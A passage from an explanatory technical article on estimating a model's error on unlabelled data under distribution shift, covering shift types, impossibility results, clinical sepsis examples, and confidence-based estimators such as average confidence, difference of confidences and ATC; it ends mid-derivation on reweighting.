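# Estimating an AI model's errors on data that has no correct answers to check against

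## The problem, and what unlabelled data can and cannot reveal

Label-free error estimation means estimating how often, or by how much, a model is wrong on data that has no recorded correct answers. The model may be a classifier that sorts patients or bank transactions, a large language model (LLM) that grades another model's work, or a numerical model of the weather. Its users usually know how well it did on other data, such as data from an earlier year, another hospital or a benchmark. The estimation methods all combine that older data, which has answers, with the new data, which has none, and they differ mainly in what they assume has stayed the same between the two.

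In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) used intensive care records from a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. They trained neural networks on patients from 2008–2010 to predict, four hours after a patient's arrival, whether the patient would die, stay long, need a ventilator or develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Then they ran the networks unchanged on later patients. Predictions of sepsis worsened most. On patients from 2017–2019, the old model's AUROC was 0.090 lower than that of a model trained on records from that period. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who will develop sepsis above a random patient who will not. Out of 100 consecutive admissions, 11 of them with sepsis, the old model missed one more septic patient than it had missed in 2008–2010.

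Guo and colleagues could count that extra patient because the outcomes were already on file when they did their study. A hospital that runs such a model today gets the predictions first and the outcomes later, if at all. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation and found that none kept the performance measured before deployment. Checks against patients' outcomes lagged because the outcomes took time to occur and staff took time to document them.

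### Error, bias and three kinds of shift

Source data are the periods or domains for which both the model's outputs and the correct answers are available, such as 2008–2010 above. Target data come from the period or domain where the model is in use and the answers are missing. Write $x$ for an input (a patient's record), $y$ for the correct answer and $f(x)$ for the model's output. A loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ puts a number on each mistake, and the model's error on the target data is the expected loss:

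$$R_T(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_T}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, $R_T$ is the share of target outputs that are wrong. In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) aim to estimate $R_T-R_S$, the change from source to target. The difficulty is in estimating $R_T$, because it depends on the target labels $y$, which are unavailable, whereas $R_S$ is easy to estimate from labelled source data.

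Part of any measured error is luck. Suppose a model predicts hospital stays half a day too short on average, and its individual errors scatter around that average with a standard deviation of four days. Over $n$ patients the mean error will be about $-0.5$ days, give or take $4/\sqrt{n}$: 0.4 days for 100 patients, 0.04 for 10,000. The scatter is random error, and more cases shrink it. The half day is systematic error, or bias, and it stays however many cases come in. A classifier that people use for counting has a bias too, and it differs from the error rate. Take 100 patients, 11 with sepsis. A classifier that misses 3 of the 11 and wrongly flags 10 of the other 89 is wrong about 13 patients, yet it reports 18 cases, so its count is 7 too high. (These are invented figures.)

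The error can change from source to target because the joint distribution of inputs and answers changes. That distribution factors in two ways, $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, and the usual kinds of shift correspond to the factor that moves:

- Covariate shift: $p(x)$ changes and $p(y\mid x)$ does not. A hospital admits more elderly patients, and a patient of a given age and condition runs the same risk as before.
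- Label shift: $p(y)$ changes and $p(x\mid y)$ does not. Flu becomes more common, and people with flu have the same symptoms as ever.
- Concept shift: $p(y\mid x)$ itself changes. A new treatment arrives, and patients whose admission records look the same now die less often.

The categories overlap. Label shift usually changes $p(y\mid x)$ too, since a cough is more likely to mean flu in flu season than in summer. But this change follows from the new frequency of flu, which can be estimated from the inputs. If flu patients cough as often as before, more coughing means more flu. In general, the inputs don't reveal concept shift in this way. Different kinds of shift can also happen at once. Chen and colleagues describe a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years later, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others, which fits neither of the first two definitions.

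Some papers use the term "covariate shift" more loosely. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri et al., 2025) applies it to any change in the distribution of the inputs, whether or not $p(y\mid x)$ also changes. This usage is reasonable because a change in the inputs can be observed. The estimation methods need the strict version, in which $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same, and nobody can observe that without answers.

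### Why every method needs an assumption

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved the central negative result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. An analyst with unlimited data would know the source distribution $p_S(x,y)$ and the target input distribution $p_T(x)$ exactly. She could determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if this knowledge, together with her assumptions about the shift, left exactly one possible $p_T(y\mid x)$.

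If she knows $p_T(y\mid x)$, she can compute any classifier's expected loss. She also needs it to estimate an arbitrary classifier's error. Suppose two candidate versions of $p_T(y\mid x)$ both fit everything she knows but disagree on some inputs. A classifier that answers each disputed input with an answer less probable under the first version than under the second has a strictly higher error if the first version is true. Her data are the same either way, so she cannot use them to determine which error is correct. Estimating an arbitrary classifier's accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the target data, since both require $p_T(y\mid x)$. A particular classifier may have the same error under both versions if its extra mistakes on some disputed inputs are offset by fewer mistakes on others, but relying on this is also an assumption.

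It follows that no single method works under every kind of shift. For example, suppose a rule declares every patient with a fever infected. In the source data, half of the patients are infected; 60% of the infected have a fever, as do 20% of the healthy. Per 1,000 patients, the rule flags 400, of whom 100 are healthy, and clears 600, of whom 200 are infected, so it is wrong 30% of the time. In the target data, we can observe only that 52% of patients have a fever.

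If the change is covariate shift, a patient with fever is still healthy 25% of the time and a patient without fever is still infected a third of the time. The error is $0.52\times 0.25+0.48\times 0.333=29\%$. If the change is label shift, fever still occurs in 60% of the infected and 20% of the healthy, and the only infection rate that produces 52% fever is 80%. The error is then $0.8\times 0.4+0.2\times 0.2=36\%$. So on the same data, the rule improves slightly under the first assumption and gets considerably worse under the second. Garg and colleagues work through a version of this with two bell curves and state that the two answers differ for every classifier. This slightly overstates the result, because a rule that is equally accurate on both groups has the same error under either assumption if the source sample is split evenly between infected and healthy.

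In the fever example, the analyst could see a change and only had to interpret it. She can face a harder case. Suppose a sepsis model was wrong on 10% of last year's patients. This year it is used on 1,000 patients, 200 of them from an outlying clinic that used to send only a handful. The model predicts "no sepsis" for all 200, with 90% confidence. Its error rate on the other 800 is still 10%.

In world A the clinic sends whoever needs a bed, as it always has, and 20 of its 200 patients develop sepsis. In world B the clinic has started to send mainly patients whom its doctors already suspect of sepsis, a suspicion that nobody enters in the record, and 180 of the 200 develop it. The clinic patients' error is 10% in world A and 90% in world B, so the totals are

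$$0.8\times 10\%+0.2\times 10\%=10\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8\times 10\%+0.2\times 90\%=26\%.$$

The figures are deliberately extreme. The 1,000 records, the model's outputs and its confidence in them are identical in the two worlds, so any statistic computed from them has the same value in both. An analyst who must give a single estimate, and wants to limit how far off she could be, can choose 18%, which is 8 points off in either world. A million more patients without outcomes would not help her. Outcomes for just 20 clinic patients drawn at random would, because she should expect about 2 errors among them in world A and 18 in world B.

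Not knowing a group's error rate matters in proportion to the group's share of the target data, which unlabelled data reveal. If the groups have shares $\pi_g$ and error rates $e_g$, the total error is $\sum_g \pi_g e_g$. If the clinic had sent 20 patients instead of 200, the total error in the two worlds would have differed by 1.6 points, which many users could accept.

Later work has found the same obstacle in related problems. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that return a list of plausible answers and must include the right one at a set rate for every class. It constructs two target distributions that match on everything observable but need different lists, so any rule that works without target labels must return needlessly long lists in one of them. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to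 Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) examines LLM judges, which are models that grade answers in place of a human. The aim is to adjust a judge's stated probabilities on a new task so that, for example, answers it rates as 80% likely to be correct are correct about 80% of the time. Without restrictions on how scores relate to correctness, every procedure that lacks target labels is off by at least 25 percentage points, on average, in one of two indistinguishable cases. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows that a judge's verdicts do not determine an agent's true success rate when the agent produces a kind of task run that is missing from the hand-labelled sample.

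These worst-case theorems show that bad cases exist and look just like good ones, but how often the bad ones occur is an empirical question. Han and colleagues state that their result leaves room for guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or a limit on how far the two distributions can differ, because each of these assumptions rules out most of the competing worlds without any labels. Garg and colleagues propose a label-free method in the same paper as their impossibility proof and report that it does well on many benchmarks.

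### Detecting a change is a different task from measuring its effect

Unlabelled data do reveal a lot, including which inputs have become common, how often the model raises a flag, how confident it is and how many fields arrive empty. Monitoring tools compare these quantities between source and target and raise an alarm when they diverge. In the clinic example, they would raise the same alarm in both worlds, because referrals jump by the same amount.

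Something close to this happened in the spring of 2020 with the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial system that warns staff about patients who may be developing sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts around the arrival of COVID-19. The model flagged 9% of patients a day three weeks before each hospital's first case, and 21% three weeks after. Total alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients, and the University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and a model that works properly should flag a larger share of sicker patients. The rise in alerts is therefore about equally consistent with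 a model that was making more mistakes and one that was working properly.

The damage a given change does also depends on the model and on what it predicts. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) follows models that predict deaths in hospital across a change of record system. Models that took the raw record entries as input lost performance rapidly in 2008, after the switch, while models whose inputs grouped the entries into clinical concepts maintained their performance best. In the study by Guo and colleagues, the death and long-stay predictions covered the same patients, so the inputs had shifted equally for both, yet the long-stay predictions got worse by more. Between the first and last periods, the share of long stays rose from 29.8% to 35.2%, while the share of deaths barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.2%. It is uncertain whether this difference explains the gap in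 performance, and a hospital without outcome data could not have seen how the outcomes changed.

Some shifts are harmless. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) makes this point against the habit of retraining a model whenever its inputs move, which costs money and may gain nothing. Others do harm even though the link between inputs and answers seems intact: *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports a fraud detector that got steadily worse over four successive periods, with no statistically significant change in $p(y\mid x)$. (A test that finds no change does not prove there was none.)

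A monitor that detects no shift does not prove that a model is still accurate, either. Chen and colleagues note that if source and target inputs have identical distributions, the natural estimate of the change in error is zero, even though the correct answers for the target inputs could be anything. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* describes a similar case, in which two hospitals replaced their troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, with a more sensitive one and the monitoring system detected no shift. The system did detect shifts at another hospital when doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests. The lack of a detected shift after the troponin change doesn't show whether a model trained on the old values interpreted the new ones correctly.

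Some evidence does link changes in the inputs to worse performance. Fernández-Narro and colleagues studied twelve years of records from the same Boston hospital as Guo and colleagues. When they grouped the years by how similar their distributions were, they got two clusters, before and after the hospital moved from one international system of diagnosis codes (ICD-9) to the next (ICD-10). Models that predicted deaths also did worse across that divide, a statistically significant association. Kopanitsa likewise found that missing inputs and late-arriving data gave early warning of trouble. Both results are good reasons to monitor the inputs. But the first is based on only twelve yearly batches from one hospital, and part of the analysis sorted patients by whether they had died, which requires knowing the outcomes. Neither study provides a way to calculate the number of errors from the size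 of an input shift, so an alarm is probably best used as a prompt to collect some correct answers.

### What each family of methods holds fixed

To estimate an error rate from a visible change in the data, a method must assume that some relationship in the source data still holds in the new data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an unchanged $p(y\mid x)$ as the common assumption in this field. This assumption justifies density-ratio weights, which give an old labelled case more weight if similar cases are more common in the new data. Methods that estimate error from the model's confidence need confidence to keep its relation to accuracy. One example is average thresholded confidence, which counts the new cases below a confidence cut-off chosen on source data. Methods that compare several models need agreement to remain a sign of correctness. *Bridging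 Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that both confidence and agreement can fail as signals under shift, and that agreement may even rise while the predictions are consistently wrong.

Error-rate correction adjusts the raw count from a judge or diagnostic test for its known rates of misses and false alarms, and it assumes that those rates also hold on the unlabelled data. When one set of rates is used for several models, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls this assumption judge invariance. Ameur and colleagues stress that it can fail even when the judge doesn't know which agent's work it is grading, because different agents produce different kinds of work. Methods that learn from past gaps assume that the new gap resembles the old ones. The last column of the table applies each assumption to world B, where any of them can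 fail without a detectable change in the data.

| Method | Quantity it assumes unchanged | What can go wrong in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the error from confidence | Accuracy at each level of confidence | The 200 clinic patients get 90% confidence and 10% accuracy |
| Reweighting labelled cases | Chance of each answer, given the input | The same clinic record now means sepsis 90% of the time, up from 10% |
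| Correcting with known error rates | Chance of each verdict, given the correct answer | The model misses a larger share of septic patients than it did last year |
| Comparing several models | Relation between the models' disagreements and their errors | A second model also says "no sepsis" for all 200 and is wrong along with the first |
| Learning from past gaps | Distribution from which the gaps between source and target error come | No earlier year saw the error jump by 16 points |

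## Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

Most classifiers return a confidence with each answer. A neural network computes a raw score $z_j$ for each class $j$ and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, $p_j=e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Its answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Computing confidence doesn't require the correct answers, so the simplest estimate of accuracy on the target data is the model's average confidence on that data.

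### When mean confidence equals accuracy

Let $S$ be the confidence of a random case, and let $C$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is calibrated if, at every level $s$,

$$P(C=1\mid S=s)=s,$$

so that of the cases with 80% confidence, 80% are right. Overall accuracy is the chance of being right at each confidence level, averaged over all cases. Calibration makes that chance equal to the confidence, so

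$$P(C=1)=\mathbb{E}\left[P(C=1\mid S)\right]=\mathbb{E}[S].$$

*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) proves this by a longer route and adds that the average over $n$ independent cases has a variance of at most $1/(4n)$. For example, if a calibrated model gives 600 cases 95% confidence and 400 cases 60%, we should expect $570+240=810$ right answers in 1,000. If the next month brings 300 cases at 95% and 700 at 60%, we should expect 705, so we can estimate a drop in accuracy of 10.5 percentage points without any labels.

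The confidence must be calibrated on the target data, but an analyst can check calibration only on the source data. Calibration can fail on the target data even under strict covariate shift. Suppose the model is 80% confident about a group of source patients. Half are young, and the model is right about 90% of them, while the other half are old, and it is right about 70%. If nine in ten patients at this confidence level are old in the target data, accuracy for the group falls to $0.1\times 90+0.9\times 70=72\%$. The chance of each answer hasn't changed for any patient, but the model's confidence doesn't distinguish the young from the old. Kivimäki (2025), in *Confidence-based monitoring*, notes that covariate shift typically worsens calibration and proposes adapting the calibration to the shifted data. One way is to recalibrate on source cases with density-ratio weights.

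The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ cases into bins $B_m$ by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy $A_m$ with its mean confidence $C_m$:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,|A_m-C_m|.$$

The gap between mean confidence and accuracy is never larger than the expected calibration error (ECE) but can be much smaller, because overconfidence in one confidence bin can offset underconfidence in another. In one simulation by Kivimäki and colleagues, a naive Bayes classifier had a calibration error of 21.4%, but its mean confidence was on average 2.1 points from its accuracy. After the inputs shifted, the errors no longer cancelled and the estimate was off by 27.2 points. A close match on source data is therefore weak evidence that the estimate will stay accurate after a shift, unless confidence also matches accuracy within each bin.

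### Three ways to turn confidence into an estimate

Average confidence takes the mean at face value. If $\bar S_T$ is the mean confidence on the target data, the estimated accuracy is

$$\hat A_{AC}=\bar S_T.$$

Difference of confidences, which Guillory and colleagues proposed in 2021, starts from the measured source accuracy $A_S$ and subtracts the fall in mean confidence:

$$\hat A_{DoC}=A_S-(\bar S_S-\bar S_T).$$

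Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg and colleagues, ignores the mean. It picks a threshold $t$ such that the share of source cases above it equals the source accuracy, and reports the share of target cases above the same threshold:

$$P_S(S>t)=A_S,\qquad \hat A_{ATC}=P_T(S>t).$$

Suppose a model is right on 80% of the source data, with a mean confidence of 85% there and 78% on the target data. Average confidence gives 78%. Difference of confidences gives $80-(85-78)=73\%$. ATC needs the individual values, so take ten cases from each side:

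- Source confidences (%): 99, 98, 96, 94, 92, 88, 84, 77, 66, 56
- Target confidences (%): 98, 95, 93, 89, 83, 75, 68, 64, 60, 55

The means are 85% and 78%, as required. Eight of the ten source cases are above a threshold of 70%, which matches the source accuracy of 80%. Six of the ten target cases are above it, so ATC gives an estimate of 60%. If all ten target cases had 78% confidence, ATC would give 100%, and the other two estimates would stay the same.

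Average confidence and difference of confidences rest on different assumptions about overconfidence. The model in the example is 5 points overconfident on the source data. Average confidence is correct if that excess disappears on the target data, and difference of confidences is correct if it stays at 5 points. If the excess is $g_S$ on the source data and $g_T$ on the target data, average confidence is off by $g_T$ and difference of confidences by $g_T-g_S$. Difference of confidences therefore does better whenever the target excess has the same sign as the source excess and is more than half as large. Kivimäki and colleagues give a condition that is too strict, stating that difference of confidences can do better only if the model's initial over- or underconfidence grows after the shift. If the excess shrinks from 5 points to 4, for example, difference of confidences is off by 1 point and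 average confidence by 4.

Guillory and colleagues also had a more elaborate version. According to Kivimäki and colleagues, Guillory's team made several copies of the training data with different kinds of synthetic noise, recorded the model's confidence and accuracy on each copy, and trained a regression to predict accuracy from the change in confidence. The regression can capture, for example, that a 7-point fall in confidence usually means a 12-point fall in accuracy. But this version takes more work, and real shifts may not follow the same relation as synthetic noise. Most later comparisons use the simple subtraction.

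Analysts often recalibrate the model before applying any of these estimators. The most common technique, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one constant $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, which lowers confidence without changing the answers. If $T$ makes mean source confidence equal to source accuracy, then $g_S=0$, so average confidence and difference of confidences give the same estimate.

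### Other metrics from an expected confusion matrix

Accuracy isn't very informative when one class is rare. If 11% of patients develop sepsis, a model that never predicts sepsis is 89% accurate. Precision (the share of flagged patients who are septic) and recall (the share of septic patients whom the model flags, also known as sensitivity) are more useful, and they require the four counts of a confusion matrix. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) estimates these counts with a method from NannyML, an open-source monitoring library. Let $p_i$ be the calibrated probability that case $i$ is positive, and let the model flag every case with $p_i\ge t$. Then

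$$\widehat{TP}=\sum_{p_i\ge t}p_i,\quad \widehat{FP}=\sum_{p_i\ge t}(1-p_i),\quad \widehat{FN}=\sum_{p_i<t}p_i,\quad \widehat{TN}=\sum_{p_i<t}(1-p_i).$$

A flagged patient with a 70% chance of sepsis counts as 0.7 of a true positive and 0.3 of a false positive. If a model flags 100 patients at 70% each and clears 900 at 5% each, the expected counts are 70 true positives, 30 false positives, 45 false negatives and 855 true negatives. The estimated precision is 70%, the recall is $70/115=61\%$, and the F1 score, which combines the two as $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, is 65%. The estimated accuracy is 92.5%, even though the model misses an expected 45 of 115 sepsis cases.

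The expected value of a ratio such as F1 isn't exactly the ratio of the expected counts, though the difference matters mainly when positives are few. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) treats each unknown label as a coin flip with probability $p_i$. Precision, recall and F1 then become sums of coin flips or ratios of such sums, so each has a distribution instead of a single value. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) also extends the approach beyond accuracy.

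Estimating these counts requires better calibration than estimating accuracy does. A model's confidence can be right on average but too high for the common class and too low for the rare one. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in networks trained on unbalanced data, which often mistake rare classes for common ones and seldom do the reverse. Using a single temperature for all classes corrects the average confidence but not the errors within each class. Li and colleagues therefore fit a separate temperature or threshold for each predicted class.

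They tested this on three image tasks with unbalanced classes, including classifying skin lesions from several institutions, under 197 shifts in total. Averaged over four estimators, class-specific settings cut the error in estimated accuracy from 6.6 to 5.8 points, in estimated F1 from 21.3 to 14.0, and in estimated precision from 31.2 to 27.0. The result is still discouraging despite the improvement, because an F1 estimate that is typically 14 points off is too inaccurate to distinguish a usable model from a poor one in most settings. The method did much better at segmentation, where the model labels every pixel of a medical scan. The F1 error fell from 12.9 to 4.7 points on two-dimensional images and from 15.4 to 4.7 on three-dimensional ones.

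Class-specific settings don't solve the problem of label shift either. When the target data contained only the two rarest of ten classes, they reduced the error from 27.0 points to 21.7. Some error remains because the settings are tied to the predicted class, and the share of "cat" predictions that are right depends on how common cats are. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best when the class frequencies match. They recommend confirming precision estimates with a modest labelled sample when the positive class is very rare or its frequency has changed.

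### An interval for the estimate

Calibrated confidence also determines how far a batch's accuracy should stray from the estimate by luck. Each answer is a coin flip that comes up "right" with probability $S_i$. If the flips are independent, the number of right answers $K$ in a batch of $n$ has a Poisson binomial distribution, the generalisation of the binomial in which every flip can have a different probability. Its mean and variance are

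$$\mathbb{E}[K]=\sum_i S_i,\qquad \text{Var}(K)=\sum_i S_i(1-S_i).$$

If a model makes 500 predictions, half with 96% confidence and half with 60%, its estimated accuracy is 78%. The number of correct answers, $K$, has a variance of $250\times 0.0384+250\times 0.24=69.6$, so its standard deviation is 8.3 answers, or 1.7 percentage points. A normal approximation gives a 95% interval of about 74.7% to 81.3%. Kivimäki and colleagues use a fast algorithm to compute the exact distribution instead, which matters for small batches.

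Kivimäki and colleagues checked the intervals on simulated batches of 100 to 500 predictions, with 10,000 trials per setting. About 95% of the intervals contained the batch's true accuracy, while the bands that NannyML used at the time were far too wide. However, they generated the right and wrong answers from the confidence values themselves, which guaranteed calibration. The simulation therefore confirms the formula but does not show how often real data meet its conditions.

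The interval is valid only if two conditions hold, and both can fail in a hospital. First, the errors must be independent given the confidence values. If a faulty scanner spoils a whole morning's images, the errors cluster and the true spread is wider than the interval. Second, the confidence must be calibrated on the target data, and the interval doesn't account for uncertainty about this calibration. In world B of the sepsis clinic example, if the model gives all 1,000 patients 90% confidence, the interval runs from 88.1% to 91.9%, although the true accuracy is 74%.

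### How the estimators compare

In the benchmark that made ATC popular, now four years old, Garg and colleagues trained standard image and text networks of the time on source data, ran them on shifted data and compared the estimated accuracy with the true accuracy. The table gives the mean absolute error of the estimates in percentage points after temperature scaling, with ATC applied to the highest class probability. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain photographs in 10 and 1,000 categories. Living-17 has 17 groups of animals, and "new kinds" means that the target photographs show kinds absent from the training data. For example, the "bear" group might contain brown bears in training and polar bears in the target data.

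| Target data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected photographs | 6.89 | 6.07 | 3.02 |
| CIFAR-10, blur, noise and other corruptions | 11.91 | 11.08 | 4.25 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 5.76 | 2.17 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.51 | 7.90 | 2.53 |
| Satellite images | 12.84 | 4.45 | 2.70 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.38 | 2.28 | 1.62 |
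| Online comments | 11.03 | 10.99 | 7.14 |
| Living-17, same kinds | 10.46 | 10.14 | 3.95 |
| Living-17, new kinds | 26.11 | 25.73 | 14.49 |

ATC has the lowest error in every row. Recalibration reduced the error of average confidence on the natural ImageNet shifts from 18.13 points to 6.02. Guillory and colleagues, however, had found that average confidence did better without temperature scaling. Kivimäki and colleagues suspect that differences in calibration error, which neither study reported, explain the contradiction.

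Their own comparison, from 2025, reverses the ranking. They trained seven classifiers that weren't neural networks on simulated data with two inputs and recalibrated them on 25,000 labelled cases. They then made hard cases more common, without changing the chance of each answer given the input, and estimated accuracy on batches of 500. Batches of that size are closer to what a monitoring system handles than the thousands of cases in earlier benchmarks. When a straight line separated the classes, the mean error was 1.3 points for average confidence, 1.6 for difference of confidences and 4.9 for ATC. ATC did worst with a nearest-neighbour classifier, because that classifier's confidence is a share of votes and takes only a few values, so no threshold fits well.

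The two results are probably compatible. If confidence is calibrated, a case whose confidence drops from just above the threshold to just below it is almost as likely to be right as before, but ATC now counts it as wrong. The ATC estimate therefore falls too far when confidence falls generally, as in the ten-case example, where mean confidence fell by 7 points and the ATC estimate by 20. In the simulations with calibrated confidence, ATC underestimated accuracy by more as the shift grew. In deep networks, accuracy tends to fall faster than confidence, so an estimate that exaggerates the fall in confidence can come out about right. This would explain why ATC does well on deep image networks and poorly on small calibrated models, though neither study tested the explanation.

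Garg and colleagues prove that ATC estimates accuracy exactly in one artificial case. The classifier in that case relies partly on a reliable input and partly on a spurious one, which merely happens to correlate with the right answer, and only the strength of that correlation changes. They also show that ATC overestimates accuracy if the range of the reliable input shrinks.

Li and colleagues ran the most recent test of the three methods on deep networks. With one setting for all classes, the mean error in estimated accuracy was 4.4 points for ATC, 7.3 for temperature-scaled average confidence and 10.4 for difference of confidences. An average of several class-specific estimators had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. But they chose different combinations for different tasks and metrics, and a user with a new task would have to choose one without target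 labels.

Kivimäki and colleagues propose a minimum standard for all such methods: the estimate's average error should be smaller than the actual change in accuracy. Otherwise, assuming no change would work just as well. In the straight-line simulation, the estimate for a gradient-boosted tree model (many small decision trees added together) met the standard under the largest shift, where accuracy fell by 3.1 points and the error was 1.1 points. In a second simulation, the true boundary was a circle, and the accuracy of logistic regression, which can only draw straight lines, fell from 80% to 52%. Average confidence was off by 26.8 points, nearly the whole fall, even though recalibration had reduced the calibration error to 0.1% before the shift and the chance of each answer given the input had not changed.

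### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

The most serious weakness of these estimators is with unfamiliar kinds of input. On Living-17, every estimator's error more than doubled when the animals were of new kinds, and ATC was still 14 points off. Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between the model's raw scores, and those gaps can be large even for inputs unlike any in the training data.

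Suppose a model predicts kidney failure from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and computes the log-odds of failure as half the creatinine level minus 2. A patient with 1.2 milligrams per decilitre gets log-odds of $-1.4$, so the model predicts "no failure" with 80% confidence. The laboratory then switches to micromoles per litre, where the same reading is 106. The log-odds become 51, and the model predicts kidney failure with essentially 100% confidence, as it now does for practically every patient. Mean confidence rises, every case clears the ATC threshold, and all three estimates go up while accuracy falls sharply. Kivimäki and colleagues recommend combining confidence-based estimates with monitoring of the inputs for this reason. Here, checking the range of creatinine values would have revealed the problem immediately.

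The model's outputs contain another warning in this example, since it now gives everyone the same answer. Researchers call the spread of a model's predictions over the classes dispersity. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared twelve measures based on confidence, on dispersity or on both. The most reliable was the nuclear norm. Put the class probabilities of $n$ cases and $k$ classes in a matrix $P$ with one row per case, and add up its singular values $\sigma_r$, which measure how much the rows extend in each independent direction:

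$$\frac{\sum_r\sigma_r(P)}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}}.$$

With 100 cases and two classes, a model that assigns each class a 50% probability in every case scores 0.50. A model that is certain of the same class every time scores 0.71. A model that is certain of one class for half the cases and the other class for the rest scores 1. The last two models both have an average confidence of 100%.

Deng and colleagues measured how closely each score followed the true accuracy of a fixed model across many shifted versions of four image collections. They report $R^2$, which is 1 when a plot of accuracy against the score is exactly a straight line. The average $R^2$ was 0.98 for the nuclear norm, 0.89 for ATC and 0.86 for average confidence. The nuclear norm's advantage over ATC varied a lot. For one network that identifies bird species, the nuclear norm reached 0.99 and ATC 0.46, but ATC was slightly ahead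 on average on images with simulated three-dimensional effects such as fog and camera motion. In a separate test of how well the scores ranked 45 models by their accuracy at finding tumours on slides, the rank correlation was 0.77 for the nuclear norm and 0.11 for ATC.

These figures aren't comparable with the errors in percentage points above, because a score that always reads 10 points too high still has an $R^2$ of 1. To turn a nuclear norm into an accuracy, a user has to fit a line on shifted data with labels. Deng and colleagues used artificially corrupted images. The real test sets lay close to that line, but a user has to assume that a new test set will too.

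Dispersity also gives a model a lower score for correct predictions when the classes are unbalanced. If 11 of 100 patients have sepsis and the model classifies every patient correctly and with certainty, its nuclear norm is 0.90, whereas an equally perfect model on evenly split data scores 1. When Deng and colleagues made some classes rarer than others, average confidence and difference of confidences remained reliable at every level of imbalance they tried. The combined measures weakened only when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as frequent as the most common one. In the sepsis example that ratio is about 0.12, so a hospital should probably use dispersity only to notice a sudden change in the model's predictions.

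### Confidence in language models

A language model that answers in free text has no fixed list of classes, so its confidence must be measured another way. One option is to ask the model for a percentage. Another, P(True), is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the word "True" as the confidence. The estimators above can use either number, but they work only if it tracks correctness.

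*Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) tested P(True) as a baseline for a new method, using open-ended versions of questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. In two of the tests, P(True) had calibration errors of 25.9 and 33.9 points. Its AUROC, here the chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one, was 46% and 53% in the same tests, about what random numbers would achieve. The models had 8 to 32 billion parameters and date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures may not apply to current large models. The figures also don't cover percentages that a model writes out itself.

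The AUROC is the bigger problem because recalibration can lower the calibration error, but a rescaling that keeps the order of the confidence values doesn't change the AUROC. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the best recalibration gives every answer the same value, the source accuracy. That value is perfectly calibrated on the source data, but the average confidence on any target data will then equal the source accuracy. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), a benchmark for models that write out long reasoning before they answer, scores both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Anyone with labelled answers from an earlier period can compute both before relying on a confidence-based estimate. If the AUROC on those answers is close to 50%, changes in the model's confidence give no usable information about changes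 in its accuracy.

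## Reweighting labelled cases to resemble the new data

Labelled source data show which cases the model got wrong. If hard cases are more common in the target data, an analyst can give the hard source cases more weight and recompute the error rate. This works even if the model's confidence is useless, because the calculation uses the model's known errors instead.

Suppose a model reads number plates in photographs from a road camera. It misreads 5% of plates by day and 25% at night. In the source data 80% of the photographs are from daytime, so the error rate is $0.8\times 5+0.2\times 25=9\%$. In the target data only 40% are. Each daytime source photograph therefore gets a weight of $0.4/0.8=0.5$, each night photograph gets $0.6/0.2=3$, and the weighted error rate is

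$$0.8\times 0.5\times 5\%+0.2\times 3\times 25\%=17\%.$$

### Why the weights give the target error

The weight in the example is the density ratio $w(x)=p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, which is how much more common an input is in the target data than in the source data. Write $\ell$ for the loss $\ell(f(x),y)$. Then

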